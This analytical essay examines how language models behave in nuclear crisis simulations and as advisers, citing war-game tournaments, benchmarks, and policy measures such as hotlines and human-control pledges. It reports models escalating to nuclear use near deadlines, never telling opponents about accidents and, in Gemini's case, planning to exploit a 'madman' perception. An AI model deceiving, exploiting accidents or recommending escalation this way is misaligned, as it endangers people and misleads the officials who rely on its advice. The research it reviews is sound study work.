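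Chance alone is unlikely to explain why GPT-5.2 won only in games with deadlines. It won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six wins came in the eight deadline games. That would happen about 3 percent of the time if the wins were distributed at random. The change in its behavior is even less likely to be due to chance. It reached 450 or above in one of six open-ended games and in all eight deadline games, and a split that extreme would occur at random only about 0.3 percent of the time. But these calculations can't separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of a more frightening scenario.

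GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of an accident. It had chosen the tactical strikes at 725 in one game and the final warning at 950 in the other, although some of the paper's footnotes wrongly say that it "chose" all-out war. Both games ended on that turn, and GPT-5.2 apparently won them. It might have won without the accidents, but if it had lost both games, its record with a deadline would have been four wins in eight.

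The biggest problem is that the games simulated nothing after the deadline, so the loser could not retaliate or recover. Deaths were not counted, and a narrow loss of territory scored the same as annihilation.

Suppose a model is behind on the last turn of a game. A conventional attack would give it a 5 percent chance of winning, and a nuclear strike would give it a 60 percent chance. If a win is worth 100 points and any loss is worth 0, the expected scores are 5 and 60, so the nuclear strike is better. Now suppose the game continues after the deadline, and a general nuclear war is worth −1,000 points. If *r* is the chance that the strike leads to general war, the strike's expected score is 60(1 − *r*) − 1,000*r*, which is lower than the conventional attack's 5 points when *r* is above about 5 percent. A model could therefore launch the strike in the first game and refuse to in the second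 without any change in its values or its caution.

The deadlines limited the number of turns, but the models went through the same steps on turn 19 as on turn 1, so the tournament also didn't test the shortened decision time that matters for early warning. It tested what a model does when it is running out of chances to avoid defeat, which is closer to Putin's position if Ukrainian forces had trapped his army in Kherson than to Carter's during a false alarm.

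Payne concludes that testers should try models under different deadlines, because a model that seems restrained in one situation may be aggressive in another. That is sensible advice even if the scenarios caused most of the change. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have been badly misled about how it might behave.

### Concessions that no model chose

No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game, even when it was losing. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 percent of choices.

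The models had milder options on their list, unlike Kennedy, who asked for a smaller nuclear option in 1961 because nobody had prepared one. The models' situation was more like that of Japan's leaders in 1941, who could have given up their domination of China but found that intolerable. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as disastrous for their reputation.

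The briefings encouraged the second attitude. In the alliance scenario, for example, the models read that backing down would lead one partner after another to defect to the enemy. The rules also made concessions nearly worthless, because a side that conceded would lose territory and the opponent could not offer anything in return. In 1962, by contrast, Khrushchev could accept Kennedy's one-day deadline because Kennedy had offered concessions of his own.

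*Trigger-Happy AI?*, a blog post written with the help of AI, argues that the models were simply following the rules of a zero-sum game with no reward for making peace. The rules explain much of the models' behavior, but not why GPT-5.2 held back and lost in the open-ended games, where the same rules rewarded escalation.

The rules also don't explain well why no model told its opponent about an accident. At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling the opponent, and doing so would not have lost them any territory. After an accident in a game against itself, Gemini wrote that it would "leverage this 'madman' perception". Opponents generally took accidents for deliberate aggression. In 1962, by one account, an apology from an American destroyer helped end the nuclear alarm aboard the submarine B-59.

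A better test would let the two sides reach a settlement that both preferred to war, and would continue after the deadline so that a nuclear strike had consequences. If models still ignored concessions under those rules, that would be stronger evidence that they neglect concessions in general.

### First use when defeat is near

Leo Keay, whose research builds on the King's College work, thinks the abstract scenarios in that work offer "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics". In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, he describes his own simulations of American nuclear strategy. One is set during a conflict with China over Taiwan in 2030, and another during a war with both China and Russia in 2035. He gives a language model material on military doctrine, historical cases and war games, requires it to weigh escalation against restraint,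 and repeats the exercise hundreds of times under different conditions.

The first use of nuclear weapons in these simulations tends to come when a country is about to lose the conventional war in a region, well before its survival is at stake. The nuclear attacks are usually limited and aimed at military operations. Few wars end in a decisive victory, and the most common results are stalemates, pauses, or bargaining after severe damage.

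The pattern resembles GPT-5.2's behavior near a deadline. A leader who is about to lose a regional war may also think there will be no later chance to recover, even if nobody has set a date. Keay's finding is compatible with Israel's restraint in 1973 and Russia's in 2022, because first use could usually follow a looming defeat even if most looming defeats did not lead to first use. To estimate the chance that a looming defeat leads to nuclear use, we would need to know how many simulations reached that point and in how many of those nuclear weapons were used. Keay's article gives neither number and doesn't name the model.

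He adds that exercises with human players and his own political-military analysis led to similar conclusions. This agreement is some support, but it is not fully independent, because the model's material included lessons from war games. The stalemates also show how much the rules matter. In Payne's tournament, the side holding more territory when time ran out won, so even a nearly even contest had a winner.

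Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Payne's deadline comparison on newer models, although he has put the code online. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the framing favored coercion, while a framing that stressed norms reduced escalation sharply. Newer models therefore still respond to how a crisis is described, but that study did not involve nuclear weapons. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) does, but it varies the language of the prompt rather than the time limit.

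## Whether AI advice narrows or widens the options leaders see

In the King's College games, language models played the leaders. A government is much more likely to use a model as a decision-support system, which gathers information or proposes courses of action and leaves the choice to a person. A president could reject every extreme option the model listed and still miss a better one that it left out. The model's list could also include an option that none of the president's advisers had thought of.

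Researchers disagree about whether AI advice is more likely to narrow or widen the options leaders see. Pessimists argue that vivid AI scenarios of war would make extreme actions look likely and keep leaders from considering others. Optimists think AI could help leaders understand an enemy and find ways to back down. Recent tests provide a good deal of evidence about what models recommend, but much less about how officials respond to their advice.

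### Synthetic foresight

The pessimists use "synthetic foresight" to mean AI-generated scenarios that people mistake for predictions. Forecasting means estimating how likely an event is, while foresight means imagining what might happen in order to prepare for it. A language model can blur the two by giving an imagined war a map, a timeline and a percentage.

Repetition can make an unlikely event seem normal. If an AI program keeps showing planners a Chinese nuclear strike over Taiwan, they may begin to build their plans around it. Models may produce such scenarios too often because they learn from scholars who have written far more about escalation than about crises that subsided. To test how these scenarios affect officials, researchers could give them the same intelligence with either a vivid AI scenario or a plain summary, then ask how likely nuclear use is and what else the government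 could do. A third group should get an equally vivid scenario written by people, since that might have the same effect.

A program may also mislead leaders about what the enemy intends. Fuel convoys near a missile base could mean an attack, an exercise or a bluff. If the program labels them "escalatory" with high confidence, an official has less reason to suggest waiting or using a hotline. Researchers could test this with disguised historical cases, including some in which suspicious movements proved harmless.

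In the worst case, one government disperses its aircraft because its software predicts an attack, and another government's software classifies the dispersal as preparation for an attack. Each side's precautions then seem to confirm the other's prediction. Something similar happened between the Kaiser and the Tsar in 1914 without computers, so a war game would have to compare pairs of teams with and without AI to show that the software made things worse.

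So far this is mostly theory. Its supporters illustrate it with invented crises, which show how the dangers could arise but not how often they would. They also accept that a well-designed system could encourage restraint.

### Understanding the enemy

Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarizes a more hopeful argument by Holmes and Wheeler, two scholars of international relations. They think AI can offer an unemotional perspective, analyze data and help leaders work out the different motives an enemy might have. They also want people to keep control, because AI can't feel the fear or trust that influences human decisions.

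Empathy in this sense means understanding how a situation looks to the enemy, which doesn't require sympathy. A leader who realizes that the enemy is frightened may think of offering reassurance as well as making threats. On the first day of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, an AI adviser could have listed the American missiles in Turkey among Khrushchev's possible motives, although a human adviser could have done so too.

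In a related article for RUSI, Keay argues that AI will matter most by helping people think differently about escalation and bargaining, and that the prospect of machines making launch decisions is a distraction from this.

Researchers could test whether AI advice widens the options leaders see by asking officials, with or without an AI adviser, to write down an enemy's likely motives and the offers they would make to it. Experts playing the enemy would then say which offers they would accept, since a longer list would help little if the enemy rejected everything on it.

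"Unemotional" may be too strong a word, however. A model feels no fear, but it was trained on writing by people who did, and it can repeat their alarm in a briefing, as Gemini did in one of the King's College games.

The two arguments concern different parts of a decision, so both could be right. The leader in the earlier example saw only two options, striking first or waiting, and would strike if he thought the chance of an attack was above 60 percent. If an AI program's scenario raised his estimate from 50 to 70 percent, he would strike. But if the program also pointed out that he could disperse his forces, he would do that instead.

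### What eight models recommended

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) examined how eight models from American and Chinese developers answered questions about nuclear policy. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis or war and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that had to decide and adding sentences. They put each prompt to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

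In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers shuffled the order each time. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Claude never recommended nuclear use, and each of the other models did so in under 2 percent of its answers.

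The models were far more restrained in this benchmark than in the King's College games, in which GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. The benchmark also tested GPT-5.2, but on single questions where it had no opponent to beat or points to win.

Jensen and colleagues worry that software that suggests nuclear threats so readily could help make such threats seem normal. This is the closest their results come to supporting the fear of synthetic foresight. But they had no human experts answer the same questions, so nobody knows whether officials would suggest nuclear threats more or less often than the software. They also didn't test whether seeing the software's answers changed officials' opinions.

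The researchers did test whether alarming language changed the models' answers. In one version of each escalation prompt, they added a sentence saying the country's survival was at stake and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The table shows the effect of these sentences and how consistently each model answered the escalation prompts.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use, no added sentences | Nuclear threat or use, with the sentences | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
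|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6% | 10.7% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.8% | 24.0% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.9% | 9.6% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2% | 13.2% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.9% | 25.0% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.8% | 17.0% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.3% | 9.8% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | 14.4% | 16.6% | 37% | 27% |

The increase was clearly larger than chance would explain for GLM (4.1 percentage points), GPT-5.2 (4.2) and DeepSeek (8.3). When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's rate clearly rose, by 5.4 points.

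Every prompt already listed nuclear use as an option, so the added sentences gave the models no new one. They may have made that option more prominent, as the pessimists fear vivid scenarios would do for people. But the researchers always added the two sentences together, so the warning about survival could have caused the whole effect.

The choice of country mattered more. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in about 10 percent of answers when advising the United States, 20 percent for Pakistan and 31 percent for North Korea. Some of this difference may reflect real policies, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use. But if an analyst in Washington tried to predict North Korea's next move by asking a model what the country should do, the answer could be more alarming than the facts of the crisis justified.

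### One question, several answers

All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. An official who asked only once would not know that the model might give a very different answer if asked again.

Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 percent of the time when asked a particular question. If an official asks five separate times and puts every answer in the briefing, the chance that at least one recommends a nuclear threat rises to about 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). Asking repeatedly would give the president more options, but it would also make an extreme one more likely to appear. If only one answer recommended a threat, much would depend on whether the briefing made clear that the other four were milder.

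A consistent model isn't necessarily safer. Gemini's answers were the most consistent, yet it recommended no escalation in 58 percent of them and nuclear use in 1.9 percent, both the highest rates of any model.

### "None of the above"

Multiple-choice questions can hide options that a model would otherwise suggest. Jensen and colleagues checked for this by rerunning one prompt from each of 17 scenarios with an extra choice, "None of the above". A model that picked it had to describe what it would recommend instead.

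| Subject | Answers choosing "None of the above" | What the alternatives looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 12 of 64 | 8 combined several measures, 3 proposed a single course, 1 held escalation in reserve |
| Arms control | 14 of 24 | All 14 proposed cooperation on certain conditions |
| Stopping another country's nuclear program | 8 of 24 | 6 combined several measures, 2 held escalation in reserve |
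| Whether to seek nuclear weapons | 6 of 24 | 5 combined several measures, 1 proposed a single course |

The original arms control questions gave models only two options, to cooperate or refuse. In the main test, GLM refused 72 percent of the time and Gemini 69 percent, but some of those refusals may have been objections to the terms offered rather than to arms control itself.

The list of options left out less in the escalation scenarios, where many alternatives resembled a listed option with something added, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Two of the researchers independently matched the 40 alternatives on all subjects to the closest listed option, without knowing which model had written each. For 28, at least one researcher matched the alternative to the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative than the model's usual answer and four were more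 forceful. Only one of the 40 included a nuclear element.

The check was small, and the same two researchers had written the scenarios, so it can't show how often models would suggest something entirely new. It does show that a short list can leave out conditions and combinations, which may be the most important part of an offer in a real crisis. Kennedy's settlement with Khrushchev was such a combination, and a list limited to a blockade, an air strike and acceptance of the missiles would have left it out.

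This also casts some doubt on what the absence of concessions in the King's College games shows. The models might have offered to withdraw if the enemy withdrew too, but the rules did not allow conditional offers.

Fixed lists could limit real advice in the same way. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, argues that the Pentagon should use language models to help it understand how a conflict might escalate, though he thinks reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. If a model only rated the strikes on a commander's list, its ratings could help the president avoid the worst ones, but they wouldn't include the option to negotiate.

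### Models compared with human players

Two exercises that compared AI with people gave opposite impressions. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models simulating the players in a US–China war game with human experts who had played the same game. The game had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and made different choices when details of the scenario changed.

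The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, in which an AI version of the US National Security Council faced the same events as a human one. The humans repeatedly raised the stakes and signaled that they were willing to confront China directly. The AI council played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. Each turn, it also gave a long list of recommendations covering nearly every angle a policymaker might consider.

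That list is some of the better evidence that AI can widen a leader's options. But the AI council kept almost the same priorities throughout the game, while the humans began to put strategic concerns ahead of immediate provocations. A president with ten minutes to decide might find a complete list harder to use than three good suggestions. And since the AI and human councils worked separately, we can't tell from the game whether the humans would have found the list helpful.

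The two exercises used different models, instructions and players, so their results don't really contradict each other, but they make it hard to say that AI is generally more aggressive or more cautious than people.

### How much the instructions matter

In early 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models run simulated countries, and the results caused much of the concern about escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarizes the experiment before repeating part of it. In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 days and chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and none reduced the violence over the course of a simulation. Escalation was sudden, hard to predict and, in rare cases, nuclear. The most aggressive model, GPT-4-Base, was the only one not trained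 on human ratings of its answers.

Elbaum and Panter thought that a user could control much of this. They ran the version of the game that starts without a conflict, using Mistral-7B, a small model that its developer had given little safety training. Their score gave more points for more violent actions. They tried adding short instructions to the prompt and lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its choice of words is. They ran each setup ten times.

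| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | — |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to balance goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation helped much less, reducing the score by 8 percent. With the de-escalation instruction, the model took no nuclear actions. The original version had averaged 0.08 per country per simulation, or about six in total across eight countries and ten simulations, so the drop to zero is based on very few events.

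The results suggest that a few words can make a model much less aggressive, at least if the model is small. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. That conclusion goes too far for nuclear advice, because they tested one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model that always avoided escalation might fail to mention a conventional threat that would have stopped an attack.

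The two methods may also affect a leader's options differently. An instruction to think about de-escalation may lead the model to suggest milder courses of action. A low temperature makes its answers more predictable, which probably means fewer unusual suggestions, including good ones. An adviser's staff who use a low temperature to reduce escalation could therefore also narrow the president's options.

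The language of the analysis can change the recommendation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* tested nine models as advisers to Alpha, an imaginary nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. Each model answered 30 times for each combination of situation and language.

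When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of English answers and never in Japanese. When the two countries were level, it did so in 93 percent of English answers and 17 percent of Japanese ones. When Alpha was losing badly, the rates were close, at 97 percent in English and 90 percent in Japanese. With Alpha ahead, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a launch in 53 percent of English answers and 13 percent of Japanese ones. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch most of the time in both languages.

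A further test with Claude Sonnet and Alpha ahead suggests that the language of the written reasoning mattered most. With an English prompt, the launch rate was 93 percent when the model had to write its analysis in English and 37 percent when it had to use Japanese. Adding the instruction to reason in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent, although a user would hardly expect that instruction to affect the advice.

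The Japanese answers often mentioned civilian deaths, which the prompt had left out. When Alpha was losing, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a launch 90 percent of the time in English but 43 percent in Japanese, and many of its Japanese answers explicitly accepted defeat. The language used can apparently affect whether the same model treats defeat as an option.

A cautious conclusion from the test is that an official may not notice which details of a prompt have shaped the options an AI gives. The test doesn't show that officials should consult AI in Japanese. The enemy in the game couldn't strike back, which removed the main reason nuclear powers hesitate. Claude also translated the prompts, which might have affected its own answers, though the drop in Gemini's rate makes this explanation less likely.

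### Will officials follow the advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers have documented it in aviation, medicine and the military, where people have accepted false alarms without checking them against other information. People with little experience of AI tend to distrust it, while those with some experience often trust it too much. Most heads of government probably fall into one of these groups.

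In 1983, Stanislav Petrov had a specific reason to doubt a computer warning of a missile attack, because it showed only five missiles. Such a reason is harder to find in a fluent page of AI advice about what an enemy might do.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that elected leaders are too confident in their own judgment to defer to AI on a nuclear launch. It adds that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". This is a good argument that a president would not let software decide. But a confident president can still choose from a list of options without knowing what the software left out, particularly if his staff used the software to prepare the list before the meeting.

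Johnson, in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, expects flexible leaders who think in probabilities to handle the same AI advice differently from leaders who hold firmly to a doctrine. Kennedy and General LeMay disagreed over the same photographs in 1962, and they would probably have disagreed about an AI briefing too.

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a Carnegie Endowment workshop where technology and regional experts discussed an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Chivvis and Kavanagh offered the group an AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. They had to decide whether to trust the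 AI, as they would with another adviser, and this slowed them down.

The assistant in the workshop was hypothetical, and the participants were experts at a research institute, not leaders. Some later accounts wrongly treat the workshop as a war game in which leaders delayed their decisions. The experts had every reason to ask careful questions, and no missiles were on the way. The workshop is therefore decent evidence that experts would want explanations, but weak evidence that a president would wait for them.

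Whether the delay is useful depends on the kind of crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy could have spent a day questioning an AI adviser. Carter would have had only minutes after a missile warning, so he could only have accepted the AI's advice or ignored it.

Chivvis and Kavanagh think an AI adviser could either reduce or increase groupthink, the pressure within a group to agree. It could challenge the preferred plan, check for major alternatives the group had overlooked, and stop people from fixing on the first option they heard. But if the group thought the AI was nearly infallible, people might hesitate to contradict it, and one participant compared its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

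They also point out that whichever agency builds the software could gain influence. The Pentagon has the money to build the most capable system, and its software might recommend different options from software built elsewhere. In 1962 Kennedy benefited from hearing advisers who disagreed with the Joint Chiefs. If every department had used the Pentagon's software, some of those disagreements might have disappeared before the meeting began.

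Leaders may also misjudge an enemy that uses AI. The workshop participants found China's intentions much harder to interpret when told that it might have let AI make some of its decisions. According to Chivvis and Kavanagh, an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg found that people were more willing to retaliate when an enemy's AI-enabled weapon killed Americans by accident than when only a human operator was involved. Someone who assumes the machine did what its owners wanted is less likely to consider waiting for an explanation.

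### The missing experiment

No published study appears to measure how AI advice changes the options that officials consider in a nuclear crisis. Jensen and colleagues leave the effect of models on human decisions to future research. The other studies either let models decide alone or asked people about AI without measuring how it changed the options they considered.

Two projects come closer to answering this question. The VCU Wilder School describes experiments by one of its professors, Christopher Whyte, in which military and policy professionals faced a simulated crisis with no AI, with AI as a decision-support tool, or with AI that had authority to decide. Comparing the first two groups is the right way to study the effect of AI advice, but Whyte was studying how an unfamiliar technology affects crisis decisions in general. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a war game with experienced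 national security professionals and finds that human decisions remain central, but it mostly covers what each side knows about the other's AI.

A direct test would give officials the same nuclear crisis, some with AI advice and some without, and record their options before and after they read any advice. The researchers should count only options the government could carry out, since a model can easily lengthen a list with impossible ones. They should also ask which options the officials would be willing to recommend. Some groups should have a short deadline, and some should get advice that leaves out an obvious way to de-escalate, to see whether anyone notices.

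Asking only whether the officials would use nuclear weapons would not be enough. Two groups might both decide against it, one because it had found a promising offer and the other because it saw no option but to wait. The second group could be in much greater danger if the crisis got worse.

Suppose officials without AI think of three workable options on average, and good advice raises this to four. If the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary, is 1.5 options, a common rule of thumb is that the study needs 16 × 1.5² ÷ 1², or 36, participants in each group for about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. But presidents make these decisions with advisers, so the researchers should compare teams. With 36 teams of five in each of the two groups, they would need 360 officials.

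## Measures to give leaders more time and more options

Some measures that could help leaders in a nuclear crisis date from the Cold War, such as hotlines and submarines that can survive an attack. Others, such as pledges that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, respond to AI. The measures solve different problems, and governments have adopted only some of them.

| Measure | What it could give a leader | Status in November 2026 | Main cost or weakness |
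|---|---|---|---|
| Hotlines | Information about what the other side is doing | In use; the US and China are setting up one for AI incidents | The other side may not answer, or may lie |
| Ending launch on warning | Time | Proposal | A real attack could destroy the missiles in silos |
| Forces that can survive an attack | Time, and options after an attack | In service | Expensive, and the enemy may learn to find them |
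| Pledges of human control | Assurance that a person makes the final decision | Statements by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states | Hard to verify, and silent on the steps before the decision |
| Rules for AI advice | Better information and more options | Mostly proposals | Checking advice takes time |

### Hotlines

Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) recounts how they used and extended it. The United States sent messages over it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 they expanded the centers' role to include communicating about cyber crises. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference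 in the American election.

A hotline gives a leader information but no extra time before a missile arrives, and the information is useful only if he can believe it. Suppose a president thinks there is an even chance that a launch is an attack, and the other government calls to say it was an accident. A government that had made a mistake would certainly say so, but an attacker might say the same thing 80 percent of the time. The call reduces the chance of an attack only from 50 to about 44 percent (0.4 ÷ 0.9). Suppose the caller also says where the missile will land, and the president's officers find that its path matches. If an attacker could supply details that checked out only 5 percent of the time, the chance of an attack falls to about 5 percent.

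Hotlines also help only if governments use them. India took two days to admit publicly that it had accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, although the two militaries had a hotline. Hotlines cost little, so critics usually object that governments may ignore them in a crisis or treat talks about them as an achievement in themselves. War on the Rocks acknowledges that voluntary arrangements are easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that a European agreement called for.

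### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI. The White House announced it in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and China's state news agency confirmed it in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing the channel as being set up, according to a Russian state media report, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

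The channel could help when a government finds an unexplained intruder in a military network. A group of American and Chinese security experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government could have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)).

Much of the design of the planned US-China channel for AI incidents is unsettled. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. He also expects the channel to need technical staff. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affected nuclear command.

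As with missiles, a denial alone would be weak evidence. A government could support its denial with technical records showing how its AI agent escaped, but those records might reveal how its best models work or how it monitors them. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

The channel may also involve the wrong officials for a nuclear emergency. The two countries held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Trade officials are well placed to discuss AI companies, but they would need to bring in the military quickly if an incident involved early-warning satellites.

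### Ending launch on warning

If a government gave up launch on warning, its president would no longer have to decide before the first warheads landed, and would know an alarm was false when nothing exploded. To do this, the government could change only its plans and training, or it could make a fast launch physically impossible, for instance by storing warheads away from the missiles.

Supporters of launch on warning answer that the threat to fire early protects the silos from attack. Which side is right depends on how much more likely a deliberate attack would become without that threat. Suppose launch on warning carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a war by mistake, and the yearly chance of a deliberate attack is 1 in 20,000. The total risk is 3 in 20,000. Giving up the policy removes the risk of a mistaken launch, so it makes war less likely unless it at least triples the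 chance of a deliberate attack. Nobody knows the real figures, but an attacker who would still face retaliation from submarines has little reason to become three times as likely to attack.

Another problem with storing the warheads separately is that both governments might rush to put them back in a crisis, and each could mistake the other's rush for preparation to attack. Changing plans instead avoids this risk, but the enemy can't verify the change, and a frightened president could reverse it.

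Ending launch on warning remains a proposal, and diplomacy in 2026 has done little to advance it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February with no successor, and nuclear-armed states have been investing in deterrence instead of cooperation, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. In November Trump, Xi and Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

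A more modest proposal, which supporters call "nuclear fail-safe", is for each government to review its own nuclear systems for ways that a weapon could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The European Leadership Network (2026), a group that works on European security, urged the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to jointly endorse such reviews around the treaty's review conference that spring. The conference ended without an agreed document, but a government can review its own systems without a treaty or trust in other governments.

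### Forces that permit delay

Submarines at sea and mobile missiles let a president wait until after an attack to decide how to respond, as long as airborne command posts and backup communications can still transmit orders. Such forces matter even more to India and Pakistan, which would hardly have time to launch on warning.

These forces are expensive and take years to build. They can also alarm the other side, which can't be sure the new missiles are only for retaliation. China's reasons for expanding its arsenal remain uncertain, according to Perry World House, and American concern about that expansion was one of the obstacles to extending New START.

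In January 2025 President Trump announced a large expansion of American air and missile defenses, called the Golden Dome. Effective defenses could give an American president more time to decide, since a few incoming missiles might do no harm. But Russian or Chinese leaders may fear that an American first strike would destroy most of their missiles and the defenses would stop the rest. That fear would give them a stronger reason to launch early.

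### Pledges to keep humans in control

By May 2024 the United States, Britain and France had each committed to human control of nuclear weapons, and an American official urged China and Russia to do the same (The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*). In November that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, all five states have now made some form of this commitment, and India and Pakistan have issued similar statements. Israel and North Korea are the two nuclear-armed states not on the list.

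These are political statements, and their wording varies. Perry World House writes that governments have not yet made "formal commitments" to renounce AI launch decisions. That is consistent with the Arms Control Association's count if "formal" means legally binding.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action, but it attached no penalties to this policy. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills on human responsibility and judgment in military AI, but Congress had passed neither by late November, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

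The nuclear-armed states were less supportive at the United Nations. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly passed non-binding resolution 80/23, on the risks of AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained (RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*). Four of the governments that voted against it had promised human control, which the resolution supports. They may have opposed it because it asks for more than their pledges do. It calls on states to publish national policies and be more open about them (South Asia Monitor's *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*).

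### What Washington and Beijing have said since September 2026

After the September summit, the Chinese government said that "AI must be kept under human control", in a sentence that did not mention nuclear weapons. According to Kim (2026) in the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, the *South China Morning Post* reported on 11 November that limits on AI in nuclear command had become a main topic in preparations for a meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin. Eight days later, the three leaders issued a declaration that covered nuclear risks, United Nations reform, fuel supplies and international courts. Anews' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026) does not list AI among the declaration's points.

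The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A nuclear attack would presumably count as a major operation. However, the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The published accounts show no new commitment on nuclear command, and the November 2024 statement is still the clearest the two countries have made.

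### Why a human decision is not enough

The pledges to keep humans in control cover the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A president is in control in this sense whether he has four minutes to decide or fourteen, and even if software has exaggerated the chance of an attack or left the best option out of his briefing. The Soviet Perimeter system might also have met this standard, since officers would have sent the final order. Nor does human control guarantee restraint, as Savitsky showed when he called for his nuclear torpedo in 1962.

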